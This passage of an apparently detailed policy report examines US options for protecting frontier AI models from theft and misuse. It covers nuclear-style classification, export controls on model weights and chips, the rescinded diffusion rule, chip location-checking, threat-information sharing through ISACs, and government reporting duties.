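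The second row would matter most in a case like Linwei Ding's, whose espionage convictions failed for lack of proof of his intent or knowledge. If Google's files had been secret under rules like those for nuclear secrets, prosecutors could have tried to show only that he had reason to believe someone would use them to a foreign nation's advantage. Ding could still have argued that he was thinking of his own start-up, but prosecutors would have had less to prove.

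### The same steps for a private model

Suppose a company has trained a model with its own money, runs it in three rented data centres, and began selling access in the spring. In the autumn its testers find that, with the safeguards removed, the model can guide a few people with ordinary laboratory training through making a dangerous virus. The government wants to classify the model.

Congress would have to pass a law before the government could classify a powerful model as secret. The Atomic Energy Act expressly denies officials any power to restrict information beyond what that Act or another law grants, so the Energy Department cannot treat a model as Restricted Data merely because it is dangerous. That might change if the model had learned secret bomb designs, since the existing penalties apply to objects "incorporating Restricted Data". The senators encouraged three parts of the executive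 branch, including the Energy Department, to work with developers to stop models from leaking or reconstructing classified information.

If the new law followed the nuclear rules, a cabinet secretary would have to make the decision to classify a model personally and in writing, which would keep such decisions rare and make one official answerable for them. The secretary would depend on tests run by others. The roadmap's funding priorities included model evaluation tools at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains U.S. nuclear warheads.

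The test for what counts as secret is harder to copy. An expert can tell from a drawing that it shows part of a bomb, but a developer learns what a model can do by testing it after training and sometimes, as in this example, after release. This makes it difficult to classify a model from creation. Congress could treat every model trained with more than a set amount of computing as secret until tests cleared it, though this would cover many harmless models. The roadmap suggested that committees explore such proxy measures where direct tests fall short, but in a discussion of AI risk generally. If Congress instead waited for test results, a dangerous model might spend months on ordinary office networks before it was classified.

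On the day of the decision, employees without clearances would lose access. Clearance investigations often take months, so the company would have few people who could lawfully maintain its main product. Congress could soften this by borrowing the wartime exception and letting existing staff keep working during their investigations. Foreign staff would have a more lasting problem, because the government normally gives clearances only to American citizens. Google, for example, does much of its frontier research in London. A treaty could allow the British government to receive a secret model, but each researcher would still need approval.

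Two of the roadmap's proposals bear on this difficulty. It urges swift processing of security clearances for AI talent, though for jobs in defence and intelligence. It also asks committees to consider improving immigration for highly skilled scientists and engineers, partly to support national security. A company that hired people through the improved immigration system might have to exclude them from its most important work if that work were classified.

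The company would also need to find every copy of the weights, including backups, and move them to guarded data centres with cleared staff and approved computers. The protections would resemble those in RAND's two highest security levels, which few companies could put in place quickly. The government already has some classified computing, including a programme for the nuclear stockpile mentioned in the findings of a 2024 energy bill before the U.S. Congress. But those machines are used for other work and have no spare capacity for a commercial service with millions of users.

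The effect on customers would depend on what the law made secret. If it covered only the weights, customers might keep using the model, because they never see the weights. But the computers running it would need a connection to the outside world, which the nuclear rules forbid, and a rival could still copy the model through its answers. If the law also covered the model's information about viruses, some of its answers would be classified. The company could hardly sell a service that might disclose state secrets to subscribers, so it would have to withdraw the model or offer a version without the dangerous information.

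The company would probably seek compensation. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and the Atomic Energy Act has its own chapter on compensation. Courts would have to decide whether secrecy alone amounts to a taking. If they decided it did, the government could owe billions of dollars for a leading model.

### Objections and replies

Commercial developers would object that revenue from today's model pays for the next one. A law that removed the best products from the market would weaken the companies whose lead it was meant to protect, and might discourage them from testing for dangerous abilities. Supporters of classification could point to nuclear energy. The 1954 Act aimed to encourage wide participation in peaceful uses, and companies built power stations while bomb designs stayed secret. Developers might likewise sell a safe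 version of a model and keep the full one secret.

This reply is stronger for some dangers than for others. Most customers have little use for knowledge of how to make a virus, so a company may be able to remove it without much loss. But attackers and programmers repairing their own code need almost the same skill at finding software flaws, so removing that skill would make the product worse for many honest buyers.

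Classification also raises a free speech objection. The main precedent is a 1979 case about *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article by the freelance journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and had pieced the design together from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government argued that the result was Restricted Data anyway and asked a federal court to stop publication.

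On 26 March 1979 Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction. He accepted that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously harm press freedom, but thought a mistaken ruling against the government might contribute to nuclear war. The magazine appealed. While the case was under way, a researcher found that the government had mistakenly put sensitive weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur student of weapons design, that contained much of the same information as Morland's article. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

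The case gives some support to both sides. One federal judge was willing to apply the born-secret rule to a private citizen, but his order was provisional, no appeals court reviewed it, and other judges need not follow it. The injunction delayed the article by about half a year, and the effort to block it failed once someone else had worked out the same information. Secrecy seems more likely to fail this way for AI research than for bomb design, because many companies and universities in several countries are working on similar problems with similar tools.

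Courts would also have to decide whether model weights are speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Nobody reads weights for that purpose, so the government could argue that banning their transfer is like restricting a machine. That argument would be much weaker for training methods, which researchers describe in papers. A law that made an independently discovered method secret would raise almost exactly the same dispute as Morland's article.

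It is also hard to decide how capable a model must be before it is classified. Elsewhere in the roadmap, the senators acknowledged that there was no wide agreement on what artificial general intelligence (AGI) means or when a system would have reached it. AGI usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. A classification framework could avoid that dispute by listing specific abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and testing for them. Experts would still disagree about how much help a model must give before it should be classified.

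The threshold for secrecy would also change over time. Secrecy imposes a heavy burden and protects little if a rival state already has an equally capable model or a company has published one. The nuclear rules make some allowance for this, since officials considering whether to classify new information in a declassified area exclude anything already widespread in open literature. A workable AI law would need to require similar reviews often, because a model that leads the field one year may be unremarkable two years later. Restricted Data is a poor template for these reviews because it has no expiry date.

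The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is a closer fit. It lets the government order a private inventor to keep a patent application secret if publication would harm national security. Each order lasts at most a year unless officials renew it, and the inventor can claim compensation. Congress could create a similar system for models, with officials reassessing the need for secrecy at each renewal. Secrecy orders are hard on inventors, but each one covers a specific invention that officials can examine. A finished model is more like a patent application in that way than like a whole field of physics.

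Secrecy would also reduce outside scrutiny. Independent researchers find faults that developers have missed, and they could no longer study a classified model. The policy section of the atomic energy law in the U.S. Code reflects a similar concern, calling for the "free interchange of ideas and criticism" that scientific progress needs. The government could clear a group of outside testers, but they would be fewer than the present research community and could not publish most of what they found.

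### Proposals for a government project

If the most capable models must be kept in guarded buildings with cleared staff, it may be simpler to build them there. Several proposals in 2024 moved in this direction. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had lost his job at OpenAI that spring, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June, about three weeks after the roadmap. He predicted that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He imagined the companies working with the government roughly as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, with the core researchers moving into a secure facility, rather than the state simply taking the companies over.

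Aschenbrenner mainly argued that no start-up could protect technology of such military importance from a determined Chinese intelligence operation. His case depends heavily on his forecast that AGI was plausible by 2027. Readers who accept that forecast will find ordinary company security alarmingly weak, but those who expect slower progress may see little reason yet to transfer so much power to the state.

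In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to report on relations with China, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission wanted long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and top priority for their supplies. These steps were mainly meant to speed up development. The contracts would also have given the government a way to impose nuclear-style access rules, but the commission did not present the steps as a plan for classifying models.

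The Manhattan Project had guards, vetting and strict limits on what each worker could know, but Soviet agents still obtained its designs. One of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, was cleared to work at Los Alamos. The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American plutonium design. A government AI project might resist hackers better than a start-up can, but it would still have to trust its staff.

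The Energy Department had a more modest plan, called FASST, to develop AI for science, energy and national security through its 17 national laboratories. Supporters wrote it into the Department of Energy AI Act, which proposed $2.4 billion a year for five years, Utility Dive reported. Officials could use ordinary rules to classify systems the government built, without relying on the born-secret doctrine. The 118th Congress ended in January 2025 without passing the bill or enacting a framework for classifying private models.

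The main federal measures since then do not make companies' models classified information. Even the strictest tier of Section 1513 works through Pentagon contracts, and President Trump's order of June 2026 does not authorise compulsory licensing. Nuclear secrecy relies heavily on licences and contracts to bind private companies, so Congress would need to create some substitute for them in a classification scheme for AI.

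## Export controls on models and chips

Export controls are milder than classification. A company can still build, use and sell its product at home, but it needs a government licence to send the product to certain countries or people. Just before its line on classifying models, the Senate AI Working Group asked committees to work out when, "or if", the government should apply export controls to powerful AI systems.

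The senators did not say whether they favored export controls on AI models. They wanted emergency funding for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, so that it could update its computer systems, buy modern data analysis software and have enough staff to act promptly. They also wanted other agencies to give BIS more help in monitoring compliance. They asked committees to investigate whether BIS needed new legal authorities for AI, and whether security mechanisms built into high-end AI chips were feasible. Chips matter to lab security because a thief who has copied a model's weights still needs chips to run them, so chip controls can make a stolen copy less useful even though they cannot prevent the theft.

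The national security chapter of the House report makes no recommendation on controlling models or chips. The report's discussion of standards mentions the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) only in connection with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. BIS put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, after which exporters needed a licence to send it almost anything covered by US export rules. Huawei's engineers also sat on the international committees that write technical standards, and some American companies held back from those committees because they could not tell whether a technical remark there counted as an illegal export. BIS had to issue clarifying rules in 2020 and 2022. AI researchers also work across borders, so a vague control on AI know-how could discourage them from speaking in the same way.

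### How a control on weights works

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations list controlled goods, software and technology, and each entry has a code. In 2025 BIS created the code 4E091 for model weights, where the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. An exporter finds the entry that fits its product, checks whether it requires a licence for the destination, and looks for an exception. If the export needs a licence and no exception applies, the exporter applies to BIS. BIS consults the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and can refuse, approve or approve with conditions.

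Exports can be electronic. A company that copies its model weights to a server in Dublin has exported them to Ireland, even if it owns the server.

Under the regulations, a company in the United States also makes an export when it lets a foreign employee see controlled technology. The export is treated as going to the employee's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, and lawyers call it a "deemed export". The rule does not apply to employees who hold a green card, and BIS can leave such releases out of a particular control. Where it applies, the company has to get a licence for the employee or keep the technology away from them. This is the part of export law closest to lab security, because it governs who may see what within the company. But the licence depends on the employee's nationality and is little evidence of their honesty. A licence would not have made it any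 harder for someone in Linwei Ding's position to upload files to a personal account.

The regulations do not cover published information. A developer that posts its weights online for anyone to download needs no licence, while one that sells the same weights privately to a foreign hospital may need one. This looks perverse, since the public release also reaches the governments that the control is supposed to stop from getting the weights. The usual defence is that officials cannot usefully control what everyone already has, and that restricting publication would raise the free speech problems of the *Progressive* case.

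### Why a licence rule does not stop a thief

A licence requirement does not stop a hacker in another country from copying weights from a server in Virginia, because he will not apply for a licence. The company he robs has not exported anything, so it has not broken the rule either. The control does give prosecutors another charge. A wilful violation of the 2018 Act carries up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for each of Ding's trade-secret counts, and prosecutors need not prove that the offender meant to benefit a foreign government. Someone who knowingly carried controlled weights to a Chinese start-up could be guilty even if he acted only for his own profit. This closes part of the gap that the Ding case exposed, but prosecutors can bring the charge only after the weights have been taken.

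Export controls can improve security more directly if the government attaches conditions to export licenses. It can require guards, locked rooms or vetted staff in return for a license, much as the Pentagon can in its contracts. But a company that keeps every copy of its model in the United States doesn't need a license, so the conditions would not cover its newest model while it is still being tested on American servers. They would reach companies only as they expanded abroad, which many want to do to give foreign customers fast service.

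### The diffusion rule

Congress did not write the framework the senators had suggested, although outside groups offered ideas for legislation. The Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) is one example. A week after the roadmap appeared, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the ENFORCE Act, which would have given BIS explicit authority to control exports of AI systems, but the full House never voted on it. BIS then acted under the 2018 law. On 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, it published what the industry calls the diffusion rule. According to the law firm Steptoe, the rule would have imposed the first export controls on AI model weights.

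BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives theft as a main reason for its controls. BIS argued that sending an advanced model to any foreign destination raises the risk of theft or diversion, even when the recipient is trustworthy and the country is an ally with strong export controls. It thought the danger greater for weights than for chips because a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly. It concluded that companies should store the most advanced American models abroad only under strict security.

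The rule applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. An Nvidia H100, one of the leading AI chips of 2024, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 25,000 of them would reach the threshold in a little under four months. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had used the same threshold to decide which developers had to report to the government.

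| What goes abroad | Position under the January 2025 rule |
|---|---|
| Weights of a closed model at or above the threshold | Licence required for every destination, with exceptions |
| Weights of such a model, if the best open-weight models are more powerful | No licence |
| Weights of a closed model below the threshold | No licence |
| Weights that anyone can download | No licence |
| A model's answers to foreign customers who reach it through an app or software interface | No new restriction |

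The rule also covered some weights that companies produced abroad, if they used advanced chips made with American technology.

The amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to its danger. Better training methods can produce a more capable model with fewer operations, and two models of the same size may differ greatly in the information they can give about viruses. The senators had accepted such proxies only as a stopgap. The second row of the table allowed the threshold to rise, since every stronger open release would have freed more closed models from the control, but nothing lowered it to catch a dangerous model trained with few operations. The rule also did not cover access through a software interface, so a rival could still have copied a model by distillation.

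Suppose an American developer had wanted to keep a copy of its newest closed model in São Paulo to give Brazilian customers faster answers. If its own subsidiary held the copy, the developer could have used a licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization without applying in advance. The exception was open to companies based in the United States and 18 other places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, but it did not cover copies in China. To give the weights to a Brazilian bank, the developer would have had to apply for a licence, and officials would have considered the country, the model's performance and the security the bank agreed to provide.

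To use the exception, a company had to make sure that the facility storing the weights had the security measures set out in three paragraphs of the regulations. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, these covered baseline security for chips and data, cybersecurity specific to AI, and personnel security. This was close to the RAND approach of protecting weights with several kinds of defence at once. But the requirements applied to foreign sites, and companies did not have to meet them until 15 January 2026, eight months after most of the rule was due to apply.

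BIS also tried to stop companies from avoiding the control by training models abroad. Data centre operators with a special authorisation needed permission to train a model above the threshold outside the favoured countries, according to the regulations on CustomsMobile. They could adapt a finished model there if the extra work took no more than a quarter of the computing used for the original. Under BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, cloud companies were also to treat it as a warning sign if a customer with a foreign parent wanted help training a model of this size.

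Most of the rule dealt with chips, and this part angered foreign governments. Companies in the 18 favoured places could generally buy advanced chips as before, and the strict limits on China and other arms-embargoed countries stayed in place. Everyone else faced a quota, which BIS measured in "total processing performance" (TPP). An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000. Ordinary licences for any one country could total at most 790 million TPP through 2027, or roughly 49,000 H100s. Companies could get more if they passed an inspection of their security and ownership, but their allowance would stay about a year behind what BIS thought a leading developer would need. The favoured group excluded countries on good terms with Washington, such as India, Switzerland and Poland.

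### Withdrawal

The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Commerce Department said the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told his enforcement staff not to apply the rule. The department promised a formal repeal and a replacement.

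These objections are stronger against the chip quotas than against the control on weights. The quotas affected a large trade and many governments, while only a handful of companies had models above the threshold, and they rarely gave the weights to foreigners. The announcement did not mention weights, and the control on them seems to have been dropped mainly because it was in the same rule as the quotas. A defender of the decision could say that the control would have achieved little because it restricted something companies seldom do, but its security conditions would have applied to the copies that companies keep abroad for their own use, where the case for those conditions was strongest.

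The rule remained in the regulations for eighteen months while officials ignored it. The date for the weight-security paragraphs passed in January 2026 without effect, and the provisions on training and storing large models were still in the published text that August. The formal repeal came into force on 19 November 2026. It removed most of the diffusion rule, including entry 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the repeal also ended the ranking of countries and the programme that approved data centres on security conditions. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the new rule's statement that its predecessor "has never been enforced".

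American export law no longer has an entry for model weights. General rules still restrict certain military uses and dealings with embargoed countries or organisations on the Entity List, and these rules can apply to weights, like almost any American technology. But no export rule written for AI now requires developers to protect the copies of their models that they keep abroad.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

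The November rule's main purpose was to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they may not buy. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives customers from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. TechCrunch put that at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the rule also covers chips already in place if the data centre later starts serving such customers above the limit. Suppliers are expected to keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers, and to treat a refusal to answer as a warning.

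The 750-chip limit is useful against a company that wants to train a large model on rented machines, but much less so against someone who has stolen one. If the stolen weights fill one terabyte, 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold the model. A spy agency or a start-up could run many copies, or serve a good number of users, and stay far below 750 chips. The limit was evidently set with training in mind, and a lower one would restrict a lot of harmless business.

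The rule also bears on the senators' question about whether new authorities are needed. BIS had long advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended its powers to such services, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS then went ahead with the rule without the bill. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, which WilmerHale read as a sign of disagreement within the government. A company challenging the rule can cite BIS's earlier advice, and if a court agreed with the company, new authorities would be needed.

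Some members of Congress wanted to narrow the administration's discretion over chip exports. Earlier in 2026, BIS had begun to consider licences to sell chips such as the Nvidia H200 to China case by case. On 21 January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, a bill by its Republican chairman, Brian Mast. It would require licences for chips above one level of computing power, ban sales to rival countries of chips above a higher level, and let Congress block a licence by joint resolution, much as it can block arms sales. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, objected that the bill would tie the president's hands, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

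Mike Rounds, one of the senators who wrote the roadmap, took up its request for a stronger BIS when he introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act with the Democrat Mark Warner. The Senate passed the bill, but it still needed House approval. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the bill would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information, and use fines to fund the scheme. BIS would have to open an investigation into any credible report within 60 days. Rounds's office said reports had identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each. Tips might help BIS find such networks, but BIS would need staff to investigate them. The bill is therefore at most a partial substitute for the staff and software that the senators asked for in 2024.

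### Security mechanisms in chips

The senators did not explain what they meant by "on-chip security mechanisms", and the phrase covers two different aims. A chip can help protect the model that runs on it, as with the confidential computing in RAND's fourth security level. It can also help the government enforce export controls, for example by showing where it is. The senators used the phrase in a passage on BIS, so they probably had enforcement in mind, and Congress has pursued that aim.

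One way to check a chip's location is to measure how quickly it replies to a message from a trusted server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A smuggler can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip seem farther away. A smuggler who extracted the key could use it on a machine in Singapore, so the method depends on how well the chip guards the key. The method also does not show who is renting the chip.

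The bipartisan Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some check of this sort. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the bill's supporters cited a congressional finding that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips to build its model. The bill would also require manufacturers to pass on credible information about diversion and the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against the misuse and theft of American chip technology.

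The committee's version is looser than talk of tracking suggests. It would give the department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The department would choose the mechanism, which could be software, hardware, physical protection or periodic audits of the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post whose writer claims no legal expertise, objects that audits need to be random or at very short notice, since an operator who knows the date can move the chips beforehand. The bill neither rules out nor requires surprise visits. It also limits the requirement to techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law.

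The senators had asked committees to find out whether location checks are feasible, and the industry has given two answers. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm Foster's account.

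In early December, Nvidia weakened the association's position by announcing that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the chips' locations for U.S. government audits. This shows that some form of tracking is practical. But smuggled chips are harder to track than those of customers who cooperate by installing the software, so the association may still be right about smuggled chips.

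Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. The AI Overwatch Act, in its current form, would keep Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips from China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act covers chipmaking equipment. Neither chamber had yet voted on the final text. The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, but a year earlier Nvidia had successfully lobbied to remove a provision giving American buyers priority for its chips. As Eastland describes them, all three measures concern chips, chipmaking equipment or access to computing power, and none would restore a control on model weights.

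## Threat information and government help for companies

Export controls do not stop a thief from copying a model, and no law yet lets officials classify a company's model because it is dangerous. An AI company therefore has to defend the models on its servers largely by itself, although the government often knows more about the attackers. Intelligence agencies intercept foreign communications and recruit foreign officials, and the FBI sees evidence from break-ins at many firms. Officials can share some of this knowledge without regulating the company, and the company can decline the help.

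### What officials can offer

Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, learns that hackers working for a foreign state have obtained a contractor's logins to an AI company's servers. Its report is secret because it would show the hackers how the agency found out. Analysts write a shorter version that leaves out the source, and an FBI agent calls the company's head of security, who cancels the logins and checks for signs that they were used. The company's response may take an hour, but releasing the shorter version can take much longer because the people who gathered the intelligence fear that the hackers will notice the company's reaction and change their methods.

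A public warning reaches more companies but contains less detail. In early September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly warned that AI companies based in China were using distillation against American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). The agencies described the tactics as "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). The large developers probably knew this already because they can see their own customer traffic. The warning may have been more useful to smaller developers and to the cloud companies that resell access to models.

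Officials can also give counterintelligence advice, which means teaching a company how foreign spies work. A spy service usually hides its identity and may approach an engineer through a paid conference, a consulting job or a government "talent plan" like the one Linwei Ding applied to. FBI agents have experience with these approaches that most AI managers lack. Officials can share this advice easily because it rarely depends on a secret source.

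Staff vetting is more delicate. An employer can check an applicant's degrees, past jobs and criminal record, but only the government can check the applicant's name against intelligence files. If it finds something, officials may be unable to explain it to the employer, and the applicant may lose the job over a mistake he never learns about. Vetting at hiring also misses people who turn against their employer later, as Ding did a few years after Google hired him.

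A recent case at OpenAI has increased the pressure for vetting. In early October 2026 the FBI arrested one of the company's engineers, a Saudi citizen and US permanent resident. Prosecutors accuse the engineer of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that Amy Kremer, who chairs the campaign group Humans First, warned afterwards about foreign nationals working at AI companies. She also said that a spy can learn a lot without stealing a model, such as what a company is working on and with whom. Her second point is a good argument for searching meeting rooms but a weaker one for screening by nationality, since an American could have planted the same recorder. According to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, Jay Clayton, who chairs President Trump's AI task force, cited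 the case as evidence of how far people will go but did not say that a state was behind it.

The government can also test a company's defences by attacking them with the company's permission. Unlike the hired team in RAND's third security level, government testers would have no commercial reason to be lenient, and some of them know firsthand how state hackers operate. But a company might hesitate to open its most sensitive systems to the NSA, which also breaks into foreign computers. Skilled testers are also scarce, and working at AI companies would leave them less time to test military networks.

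Companies can help the government in return by reporting attacks. If OpenAI had reported its 2023 intrusion, the FBI could have compared the hacker's methods with those in other cases, which OpenAI could not do itself. Companies hesitate to report because they fear lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity. A reporting channel therefore needs either a legal duty to report or enough legal protection that companies will report voluntarily.

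### How an ISAC works

American industries have built such channels for more than 25 years. In 1998 President Clinton encouraged them to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), through which companies in one sector exchange warnings about threats. Banks opened one of the first in 1999. Health-ISAC, which serves hospitals, insurers, drug companies and makers of medical devices, is a non-profit that its members fund through dues.

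Suppose a clerk at an Ohio hospital opens a fake invoice and malicious software begins to lock the hospital's files. The security team records the sender's address, the server the software contacts, and the file's hash, a short string of characters that identifies the file. The team sends these details to Health-ISAC and can ask it to withhold the hospital's name. Analysts there check whether other members have seen the same signs and send an alert. A drug company in New Jersey can then set its mail system to reject the file before any staff open it.

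Each alert has a colour that shows how widely recipients may share it. Red alerts are only for the people who received them. Recipients may share amber alerts with colleagues and clients who need to know, green alerts with others in their field, and clear alerts with anyone. The colours are a convention, not a law, so the system depends on members trusting one another.

Sharing threat information also depends on legal protection, since a hospital that describes its own break-in gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from lawsuits over sharing threat information and lets competitors exchange it without breaking antitrust law. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, the law also protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise violate wiretapping rules. The law covers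 technical signs of an attack fairly clearly, but it is less clear that it covers a report that a suspicious recruiter has approached three engineers, which is the kind of warning an AI company might most want from a rival.

Executives and officials could also meet under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), a Homeland Security framework with its own liability protections, until the department closed it in 2025. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CISA set up a successor, ANCHOR-CI, in July 2026 to expand information sharing. The new council's charter omits CIPAC's liability protections. In Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, Errol Weiss, the centre's chief security officer, said the government must deal with the legal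 risks that keep companies from discussing sensitive incidents.

An ISAC suits hospitals because criminals send the same malicious file to hundreds of them. The most capable states tailor their operations to one target, so the fingerprint of a tool they built to break into one AI company may never appear at another. An AI-focused centre would therefore help least against the attackers in RAND's highest level. It could help more against attacks that recur, since several developers may use the same cloud provider or software supplier, and a rival that distils one company's model may use the same payment cards to open accounts at another.

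Frontier developers are also few enough that their security chiefs can call each other. Several of these companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. A government-backed centre would add the agencies' own warnings and could bring in smaller developers, chip suppliers and data centre operators. It would also hold information about weaknesses across the industry, which would make it an attractive target for spy services.

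### The lines in the two reports

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group encouraged committees to explore whether an AI-focused Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) was needed as an interface between AI companies and the federal government "to support monitoring of AI risks". The senators put this in their chapter on safeguards against AI risks, not the one on national security, and did not mention theft.

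That purpose affects who would take part and what they would report. A centre for monitoring AI risks might collect evidence from safety researchers that a model can help someone make a virus or that it deceives its users. To prevent theft, a centre needs security teams to share logs of failed logins and accounts of suspicious approaches to staff. One organisation could do both jobs, but a committee that followed the senators' wording could have set up a centre that only monitored AI risks.

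In the national security chapter, the senators promised to work with committees and agencies to stay informed about adversaries' AI research and capabilities. They also acknowledged that intelligence agencies were already monitoring adversaries' AI, including any progress towards artificial general intelligence, and encouraged committees to consider legislation to strengthen this work and make sure it continued. Such monitoring helps lab security indirectly. Officials who know how good a rival's models are can judge how much a stolen American model would help that rival, and an unexplained jump in quality may be a sign of theft. But monitoring foreign models does not necessarily identify who is trying to break into American labs. The agencies were still watching in March 2026, when AI was a major theme of their annual threat report, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI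 as a top global threat in new report* (2026).

The House report's national security chapter has one sentence on rivals' attempts to steal from AI companies, which notes that the October 2024 national security memorandum made competitors' operations against the domestic AI sector a top intelligence priority. None of the chapter's recommendations follow up on this. They mainly concern the government's own use of AI, such as the call for "robust oversight" of Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons that The Washington Times (2024) highlighted. The Task Force could have asked the intelligence committees to check whether the agencies had acted on the new priority, or whether companies were receiving useful warnings. This omission is harder to explain than the senators' silence on theft, because the Task Force had read the memorandum and evidently thought the subject worth noting.

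### The reporting duty of 2023

When the two groups wrote their reports, the government already had a way to learn about companies' defences. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to require reports from companies training models above the computing threshold. These companies had to tell the Commerce Department who possessed the weights and what "physical and cybersecurity measures" protected them. They also had to report how they protected the training process and the results of their safety tests.

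The order set no minimum for these protections, so a company could have reported weak defences and still complied in full. Officials also had no programme for inspecting the protections. But the reports would have let officials compare developers and offer help to those with the weakest security, and they included unreleased models, which procurement rules mostly don't cover. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. BIS had not finalised it when President Trump took office and rescinded the order in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

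Nothing has replaced the duty. Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), aims in part to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but its working provisions do not require companies to describe their security. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Trump had cancelled a stricter version more than a week earlier, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness.

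Under the 2026 order, developers may voluntarily give officials access to a powerful model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Every copy or connection that officials receive is another place from which a spy could steal the model, so the order makes this access subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk. The bill that Senators Banks and Gillibrand introduced that September would go further and bring back a duty to report on security, but only for large Pentagon suppliers.

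### Two national security memoranda

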